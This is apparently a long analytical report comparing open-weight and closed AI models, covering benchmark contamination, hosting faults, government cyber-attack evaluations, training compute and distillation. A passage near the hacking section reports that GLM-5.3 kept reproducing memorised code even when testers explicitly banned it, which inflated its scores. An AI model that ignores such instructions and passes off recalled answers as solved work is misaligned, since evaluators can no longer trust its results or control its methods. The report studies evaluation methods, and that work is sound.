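The simplest explanation is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model partly memorises them. A contaminated model should do better on leaked questions than on new ones of the same kind. This could explain why V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but by 16 on PortBench, which also tests software skills. However, the two tests involve different work, and V4 Pro's gap on the hacking exercises was almost as large as on PortBench even though the exercises came from a training platform. Kimi K3.1 Pro's low scores on HLE-Diamond are also hard to explain by heavy contamination, unless closed models had memorised the questions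 too.

Developers can also tune a model to a test by training it on thousands of similar tasks, without using any of the test's own questions. The model gets better at that kind of task, but its score overstates how good it is at everything else. Tuning would help on any test with a familiar format, including a private one, but much less on unusual tests.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the frontier. He points to WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese models' success to overfitting, since they do unexpectedly well on many other tests. He adds that closed developers can have the same problem, citing Google's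 Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark scores but which few people used for agent work.

The third explanation is that open-weight developers train on a narrower range of tasks. Models now learn much of their skill in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. According to Lambert, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that resembles a popular test, but to struggle in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where much of the useful data is private.

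Narrower training should make models do poorly on new kinds of work whether or not the test is public, and scores on Terminal-Bench-Science fit this explanation. Most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested score below 10% on it, while even the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 20%. Coding results are similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on command-line tasks, a format that developers have trained on for more than a year, but is well behind on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.

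Tuning and narrower training are hard to tell apart, since both mean that a model has practised some kinds of work much more than others. Together they fit the results better than contamination does. The 17-benchmark study suggests, as speculation, that developers also tune to private tests, to a lesser extent, and that open-weight models are further behind on real work than even the private tests show. This is plausible because closed developers have more paying customers and so see more of the tasks that people need done.

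### Reasons the private lag could be too long

Other explanations suggest that private tests overstate the lag. The best documented is faulty hosting. Testers often rent access to large open-weight models from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. They may avoid the developer's own service, particularly a Chinese one, to keep the developer from seeing private questions. According to the 17-benchmark study, its researchers do this for WeirdML, METR for the time-horizon tests, and Epoch AI for FrontierMath. These make up four of the study's eight private benchmarks, because FrontierMath counts as two.

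Hosting companies can damage a model without anyone noticing. They may compress the weights to save money, limit how much text the model can produce, or make mistakes in the code that passes its instructions to other software. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how to measure the damage. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on machines it rents, following the developer's instructions, then gives each hosting company's version the same three tests: 500 tasks that require the model to use software tools, 250 very hard questions, and 25 questions about long documents.

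The first results came out in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts for three models:

- For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest limits on output scored half of the reference result or less on the hard questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.
- For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts solved 22% of the tool tasks, against 37% for the reference.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

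A year earlier, Willison (2025) had described the same problem in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, which reported surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics contest that Artificial Analysis ran 32 times per host.

Losses like the one for GLM-5.2 are large enough to add months to a measured lag, but they can't explain CAISI's results because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself. They also probably don't explain a poor V4 Pro score elsewhere, since many hosts matched the reference. Faulty hosting could therefore have inflated the study's estimate of 8 to 10 months, but not CAISI's estimate of eight months.

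Closed developers' access to "private" tests is harder to measure. A tester can run an open-weight model on a private machine, but testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer, and they could leak each time. Comparing ARC-AGI-2 with PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated, provides a rough check. If exposure had helped closed models a lot on ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's gap should be wider there than on PortBench. But GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 4.4 times V4 Pro's on one test and 4.5 times on the other. This gives no sign of a large effect, though the tests are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

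The last possibility is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get the best out of the open-weight model. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a difference nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum effort, so low effort doesn't explain its result. However, CAISI also used a generic agent program, which may have lowered the model's score. Rerunning PortBench with a program designed for DeepSeek's model would test this, but CAISI hasn't reported doing so.

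The evidence is therefore stronger for a longer lag on unfamiliar and difficult tasks than for a longer lag on private tests as such. Contamination is the easiest cause for testers to isolate, because they could compare public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Artificial Analysis made one such comparison possible in October, when it published a new sample of questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of what models know and how often they make up answers. It adjusted the sample so that models get consistent results on the public and private sets. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on them.

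## Is the lag longer for hacking and long autonomous tasks?

Government testers measure hacking more closely than almost any other skill, and their tests include both short exercises and attacks that would take a skilled person many hours. Open-weight models fall further behind as the tasks get longer. It is much less clear whether they trail further in hacking than in general capability, because testers' estimates of the lag differ by several months for the same model.

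### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

UK AISI published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the best open-weight hacking model when they were released.

Each of the 70 narrow tasks tests one skill, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

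The long test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
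|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest closed model on the range | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost per range run | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |

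GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so the match wasn't due only to easy tasks. On the range, it kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the range is worse than the table suggests, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best closed hacking model even when Anthropic released it. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models.

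Both models' lag was therefore at least two months longer on the range than on the narrow tasks. The same testers ran both kinds of test, so this is better evidence for a longer lag on long tasks than any comparison of results from different organisations. AISI still treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

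AISI's earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has shortened most clearly on the narrow tasks, where it is now four to five months. On the cyber range, it is almost seven months, which is still within the earlier estimate.

The narrow-task costs in the table cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. AISI calculated all the costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. The range lacks active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI warns that the July results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

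### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed models. The assessment was published a week after Moonshot launched K3 and before the model's weights were due out.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
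| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine but never reached the last and most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

The agencies don't convert these scores into a lag, but CAISI's earlier results allow a rough minimum. CAISI had given GPT-5.5 41% on ExploitBench, so a public closed model was already above Kimi K3's 32% by 23 April. That is 95 days before 27 July, when Moonshot was due to publish the weights. If an older closed model had also passed 32%, the lag is longer. By coincidence, 95 days is also Raschka's figure for Kimi K3's general capability at release. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% in that earlier test and not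 24%, so scores from the two reports may not be exactly comparable.)

The assessment was preliminary. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, so its overall hacking score depends only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

### A first success and an average

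Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of AISI's results, reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

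The lag between first successes is 111 days, or a little over three and a half months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the scheduled release of Kimi K3's weights. But Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's. If Kimi K3 is instead matched to the older closed model it most resembles, as AISI does, the lag is about five and a half months, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February.

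The difference is larger in how long open-weight models take to match Mythos Preview itself. By the end of July, they had matched its first success but not yet its average.

A first success also depends on luck and on the number of attempts. A model that finishes one run in twenty on average has a 40% chance of finishing at least one of ten. Opus 4.6 might have been capable of completing the range even though it didn't in its ten runs. Kimi K3 completed one run and Mythos Preview completed three, and both results would be quite likely if each model's true completion rate were 20%. The averages separate the two models better because they use every run.

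A model's first success shows when an attack becomes possible for someone who can retry, while the average is a better guide to how reliable the model is. By July, the best closed models were finishing six or seven runs out of ten.

Mythos Preview was also never open to the public, so it isn't part of the closed frontier. Four publicly released closed models had finished the range by the time of the joint assessment. The lag to a first success would be shorter than 111 days if counted from the first of them.

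### Four months or seven for GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and the model soon replaced Kimi K3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Four organisations have since compared it with closed models and got quite different results.

CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. If that counts as a match, GLM-5.3 trails Mythos Preview by just under five months.

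The longest direct estimate of the lag comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026). It uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. According to Epoch AI, the Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. That gap is an upper limit on the lag, since GLM-5.3 may have got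 further than GPT-5.2 did.

Lee and Barry may disagree with CAISI partly because they measured the lag from a different date. If they counted back from their publication date of 16 October, GLM-5.3's lag on the day its weights came out was about a month and a half shorter than their estimate, or roughly four and a half to five and a half months, which is close to CAISI's estimate. If they counted back from the release, their estimate differs from CAISI's by two to three months.

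The mix of skills tested probably matters too. *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, in The Standard, reports Z.ai's own results, which nobody had independently verified at launch. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, an attack-building test, against Mythos 5's 78.0%. An index made mostly of attack-building tests, like the Cyber ECI, should therefore show a longer lag than a broader one. Anthropic's comparison doesn't fit this explanation, because it also covers working attacks but shows near parity.

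Z.ai also ran a timed test of attack development. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The closed model's lead grew from 76 tasks at two hours to 117 at six.

These results don't show that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI (2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for hacking, at six to seven months compared with four for general capability. However, its stricter estimate for general capability is six months, which removes most of the difference.

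### Furniture assembly and METR's time horizons

There is less evidence from outside hacking. On 23 September Epoch AI reported results from a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

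With so few photos, chance could easily move a score by six or seven points. Scores rose by about five points a month on average, so an error of that size would change the estimated lag by little more than a month. The seven-month figure is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong. It is longer than most estimates of the general lag, including Epoch AI's own. But each question is short, so the result suggests that open-weight models are weak at reasoning about images rather than at sustained work.

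METR's time horizons measure sustained work more directly. Its latest dated result for a leading open-weight model appears to be from November 2025, when it estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little under an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, had about the same time horizon, so the lag was about eight and a half months. METR (2026) replaced its task suite in January, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new suite changed the estimates for several models, so Kimi K2 Thinking's result isn't directly comparable with newer ones.

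Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, which uses METR's data, is about half the lag found for Kimi K2 Thinking, but the two are compatible. Mozilla's trend lines imply a longer lag on shorter tasks. If 4.4 months applies to eight-hour tasks, the lag on one-hour tasks was about 9.2 months, which is close to the Kimi result. Mozilla's shorter figure for late 2026 depends on open-weight models having kept up their faster pace on tasks of many hours, and AISI's range gives some reason to doubt that they have.

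### Token limits and generic tools

The main objection to the hacking tests is again weak elicitation. AISI partly concedes this. It made no special effort to tune its set-up for the models, and says it probably underestimates their maximum ability slightly.

Token limits are one possible cause. Some models write far more text than others to reach the same point, so a fixed limit stops them sooner. Kimi K3 is one of the models that use more tokens, so it might have got further on the range with a higher limit. The limit doesn't seem to have affected the comparison on the narrow tasks. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

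GLM-5.2 stalled on the range rather than running out of time, so a higher limit might not have helped it much. To remove the whole difference between its two lags, it would have to raise its average from 11 steps to Opus 4.6's 16. Better tools could conceivably do that if the model was losing track of its plan, but a slight underestimate of its ability would not explain the whole difference.

Limiting tokens rather than money also favours expensive models. One run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would pay for almost two runs with GLM-5.2 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. More runs don't raise the average number of steps, but they raise the chance that at least one run goes well. If Kimi K3's true completion rate is one in ten, seven attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one complete attack. Repeated attempts would help less against a real network, where failures might alert the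 defenders.

Generic agent programs may also hold open-weight models back. Two tests from November 2026 suggest how these models perform in other settings. In one, A Security, an Israeli company, put seven models into its own system of four cooperating agents and gave each the same 100 leads to investigate in web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better than GLM-5.3 per run.

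A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have memorised them. But the company sells the system it was testing, and the test included no Anthropic model. The system also gives each agent a specific lead, which removes most of the long planning on which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst. The result is good evidence that a specialised system can make open-weight models competitive on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do so for whole attacks.

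Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whole attacks on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, met 81% of objectives overall and DeepSeek met 73%. That eight-point gap is small for a comparison with a restricted model. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap again grew with the length and complexity of the attack.

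Some errors instead inflate the models' scores. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, and found that code memorised from training had contributed to roughly 80% of these successes. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly banned it. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily shorten the measured lag, but it makes scores on such tests a poor guide to how well any model would do on unfamiliar software.

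### Whether filtered outputs leave a gap

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a different explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of general knowledge and programming but very little hacking. It could then do well on general benchmarks while remaining poor at building attacks.

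Some results fit this account. GLM-5.3 scores level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which resembles ordinary code review, but much lower at exploiting them, a task that filters are more likely to block. Lawfare described a similar pattern in Kimi K2.5 early in the year. An independent evaluation had found that model competitive on structured security tasks but weaker than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at discovering and exploiting flaws.

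The same pattern would appear if building attacks were harder than finding flaws, or if closed developers had trained for it earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jumps only about three months before Kimi K3's launch, so Kimi K3 would probably not have matched them whatever its training data. If the hypothesis were right, a model trained this way should be further behind in hacking than in general, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. This is only a partial test, because the accusation was about Moonshot, not GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai.

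GLM-5.3 is the more telling case. Z.ai says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and added hacking ability through further training in longer and more varied task environments. The two agencies measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reports 54% for GLM-5.3. Even if Z.ai's figure is somewhat high, that is a large gain in about two months. Z.ai's description doesn't rule out that the extra training used another model's outputs. But if filters left a gap in GLM-5.2, Z.ai closed much of it in one round of training.

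## How do open-weight developers keep up with less computing power?

Open-weight developers seem to stay within months of the best closed models while using roughly a tenth of the training compute. In the data behind its May 2026 lag estimate, Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

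| Model | Access | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (revised) | Open-weight | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open-weight | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 |
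| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, so the factor of 11 could be well off. But the compute gap also appears between models with firmer estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's revised R1, which reached the same score three months later. Open-weight developers also improved without using much more compute. Between May 2025 and January 2026, their best score rose by six points, while the compute they used for a final training run rose by less than half.

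### How long a tenfold disadvantage should last

Training methods improve, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. Suppose it falls by a factor a each year. If a closed model reaches some level with compute C, then t years later the same level takes only C ÷ aᵗ. A developer with 1/R of the compute can reach it once aᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R ÷ ln a

For R = 11 and a = 3, t is 2.40 ÷ 1.10, or 2.2 years. The delay is very sensitive to a.

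| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Basis for the value | Delay at R = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 26 months |
| 6 | Illustrative middle value | 16 months |
| 10 | Median of a direct estimate that its makers distrust | 12.5 months |
| 16 | Median across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 60 | Weighted average across the same levels | 7 months |

The value of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In later work on the ECI, Ho and colleagues found a faster rate but called it broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

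The two highest values come from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post. For levels five points apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the post identifies the models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute for that level. The median fall was 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and found a median of about 10, but they considered the method unreliable because the results ranged from 2 to 400.

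The LessWrong results are at least as scattered, from about 2 at one level to 30,000 at another. A commenter blamed two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew the point. The author's overall estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the compute would reach the same level 9.6 months later.

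For Kimi K2.5's delay of 5.7 months behind GPT-5, *a* would need to be about 170, near the top of that interval. But Kimi K2.5 fell slightly short of GPT-5, and the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, after 8.4 months. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for Kimi K2.6, but if it used as much as Kimi K2.5, *a* needs to be only about 32. A good part of the puzzle therefore comes from counting a near miss as a match. More of it disappears if public benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models perform, since a true lag of 8 to 10 months is close to what the formula gives when *a* is 16 to 60.

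### Where the formula could fail

The formula assumes that the closed model used no more compute than it needed, and some clearly used more. Kimi K2.5 outscored Grok 4 on about one eighty-sixth of the compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 is right, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. A follower only has to make up for the compute that the closed model needed. If GPT-5 could have been as good on half the compute, or if the estimate of its compute is twice the true figure, the delay at a = 16 drops from 10 months to about 7.5.

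The rate a is also unlikely to be constant. DeepSeek's revised R1 came within about a point of OpenAI's o1 after 162 days, using perhaps a tenth of the compute, which would require a to be about 180. Both companies had just begun training models to reason at length, which improved scores far more than an ordinary year of better methods. A rate measured across such a change will be too high for periods without one.

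Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they do more computing each time they answer. A developer can make up for some missing training compute by letting the model think for longer, and the formula leaves out this extra computing. The estimates may also omit much of the compute used after pre-training. The LessWrong analysis, whose data end in 2025, assumes that this is under a tenth of the total for most of the models it covers. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

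The largest omission from figures for final training runs is probably research compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the whole project, including experiments, took more. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A factor of 11 between two final training runs is a poor measure of the difference in total resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) together, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

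### Six explanations, from best to worst supported

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) judges each possible explanation by whether it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. That is the right test for whether open-weight developers can overtake, but a shared improvement can still shorten the lag. It lets them match each earlier closed model sooner, even though the best closed models have improved by then.

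The explanations below are in order of how well the evidence shows that each one helps open-weight developers keep up:

1. efficient architectures
2. published methods, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning
3. distillation
4. diminishing returns to compute
5. knowing that a result is possible
6. movement of researchers between companies

The order is a poor guide to the size of each effect. Distillation, for example, could easily matter more than architecture, but its effect on flagship models is harder to measure.

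### Using a few weights at a time

The leading open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design. The developer divides most of the weights into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2.5*, a reference page on the model, lists 384 experts, of which eight process each token along with one that always runs. About 32.6 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion weights are therefore active at a time. Later models are similar. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models, lists 40 billion active weights out of 743 billion for GLM-5.3 and 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

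A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the earlier Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens. With 32.6 billion active weights, that would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5. The other half presumably went mostly into the earlier model. With every weight active, the same 15 trillion tokens would have taken 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's figure for all of GPT-5.

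That 32-fold saving is an upper limit, because a model that used all its weights at once would not need a trillion of them. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models give a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-72B uses all of its 72 billion weights for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. According to the LessWrong post, the newer model took about a tenth of the training compute. It beat the older model when allowed to reason, and the two were very close without any reasoning training.

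A tenfold saving in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. Alibaba trained both models, so differences between developers can't explain the saving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, though, because Alibaba will also have improved its data and may have trained the newer model on other models' outputs.

Developers have also made smaller efficiency gains. DeepSeek found a way to do attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, with less computation. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with an algorithm called Muon, which speeds up the training of the layers that do most of the calculation (SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) briefly describes it).

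Some argue that scarcity produces such ideas, because a company short of compute has more to gain from a risky method, and a company with an enormous training run has more to lose if the method fails. Epoch AI considers this but expects large developers to innovate at least as fast, because they can run the experiments that show whether a method works at scale. They can also use DeepSeek's published ideas. Efficient design is therefore strong evidence for a high a, but weak evidence that open-weight developers have an advantage of their own.

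### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the clearest example of a method that spread quickly. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI used o1-preview to show what this method could do, but hid the model's full reasoning and published few details.

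DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had already pre-trained. It used a modest set of worked examples to teach V3 to write out its reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning at scale on the model's own attempts. It also trained a version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained model, without worked examples. This was less efficient and the resulting model was somewhat erratic, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, but it showed that reinforcement learning works without another model's reasoning to copy.

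Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The often-repeated training cost of about $6 million, which Khawam also reports in *The case for imposing costs on China's AI distillation campaigns*, is less useful because the cost of a final run leaves out experiments, staff and failed attempts. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

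DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the training. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all released reasoning models within the following year. Lambert thinks Chinese developers gain a lot from building openly on each other's work, whereas American companies keep their methods secret and ideas leak out through conversations between friends. He admits this difference might not matter in the long run.

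Even a developer who learns a new method on the day a closed model is released still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes. If that is about right, a lag of four to six months leaves one to three months to work out what to do. Developers can shorten the training by keeping an existing base model and repeating only the later stages, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

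However, MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying published methods were enough. Chinese developers may also have more compute for experiments than their official purchases suggest. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes smuggled chips and remote access to chips abroad as ways round American export controls. Such chips wouldn't change the estimate of Kimi K2.5's pre-training compute, which is based on the model's size and the amount of training data.

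### Distillation: what is alleged and what is documented

Strictly, distillation means training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to every possible next word. Developers of closed models don't share those probabilities, so open-weight developers can only use the text those models produce.

Anthropic has made the most specific accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert says he considers DeepSeek's total too small to have affected its next model. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected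 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the set of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, had 20 billion.

In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its claims.

Chinese documents confirm the practice on a smaller scale. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The review shows that the method is common in Chinese research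 and industry, but not how much it contributed to any flagship open-weight model.

American developers also train on text from other models, and may do so legally when those models are open-weight. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling.

### What distillation is worth

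Controlled tests provide strong evidence that distillation works on small models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score from 0.8% to 3.4%. Adding reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, training on answers alone led to a score of 11%, and adding reasoning text raised it by only one to five points.

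DeepSeek's own distilled models show what gets lost. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or some 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Active weights | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
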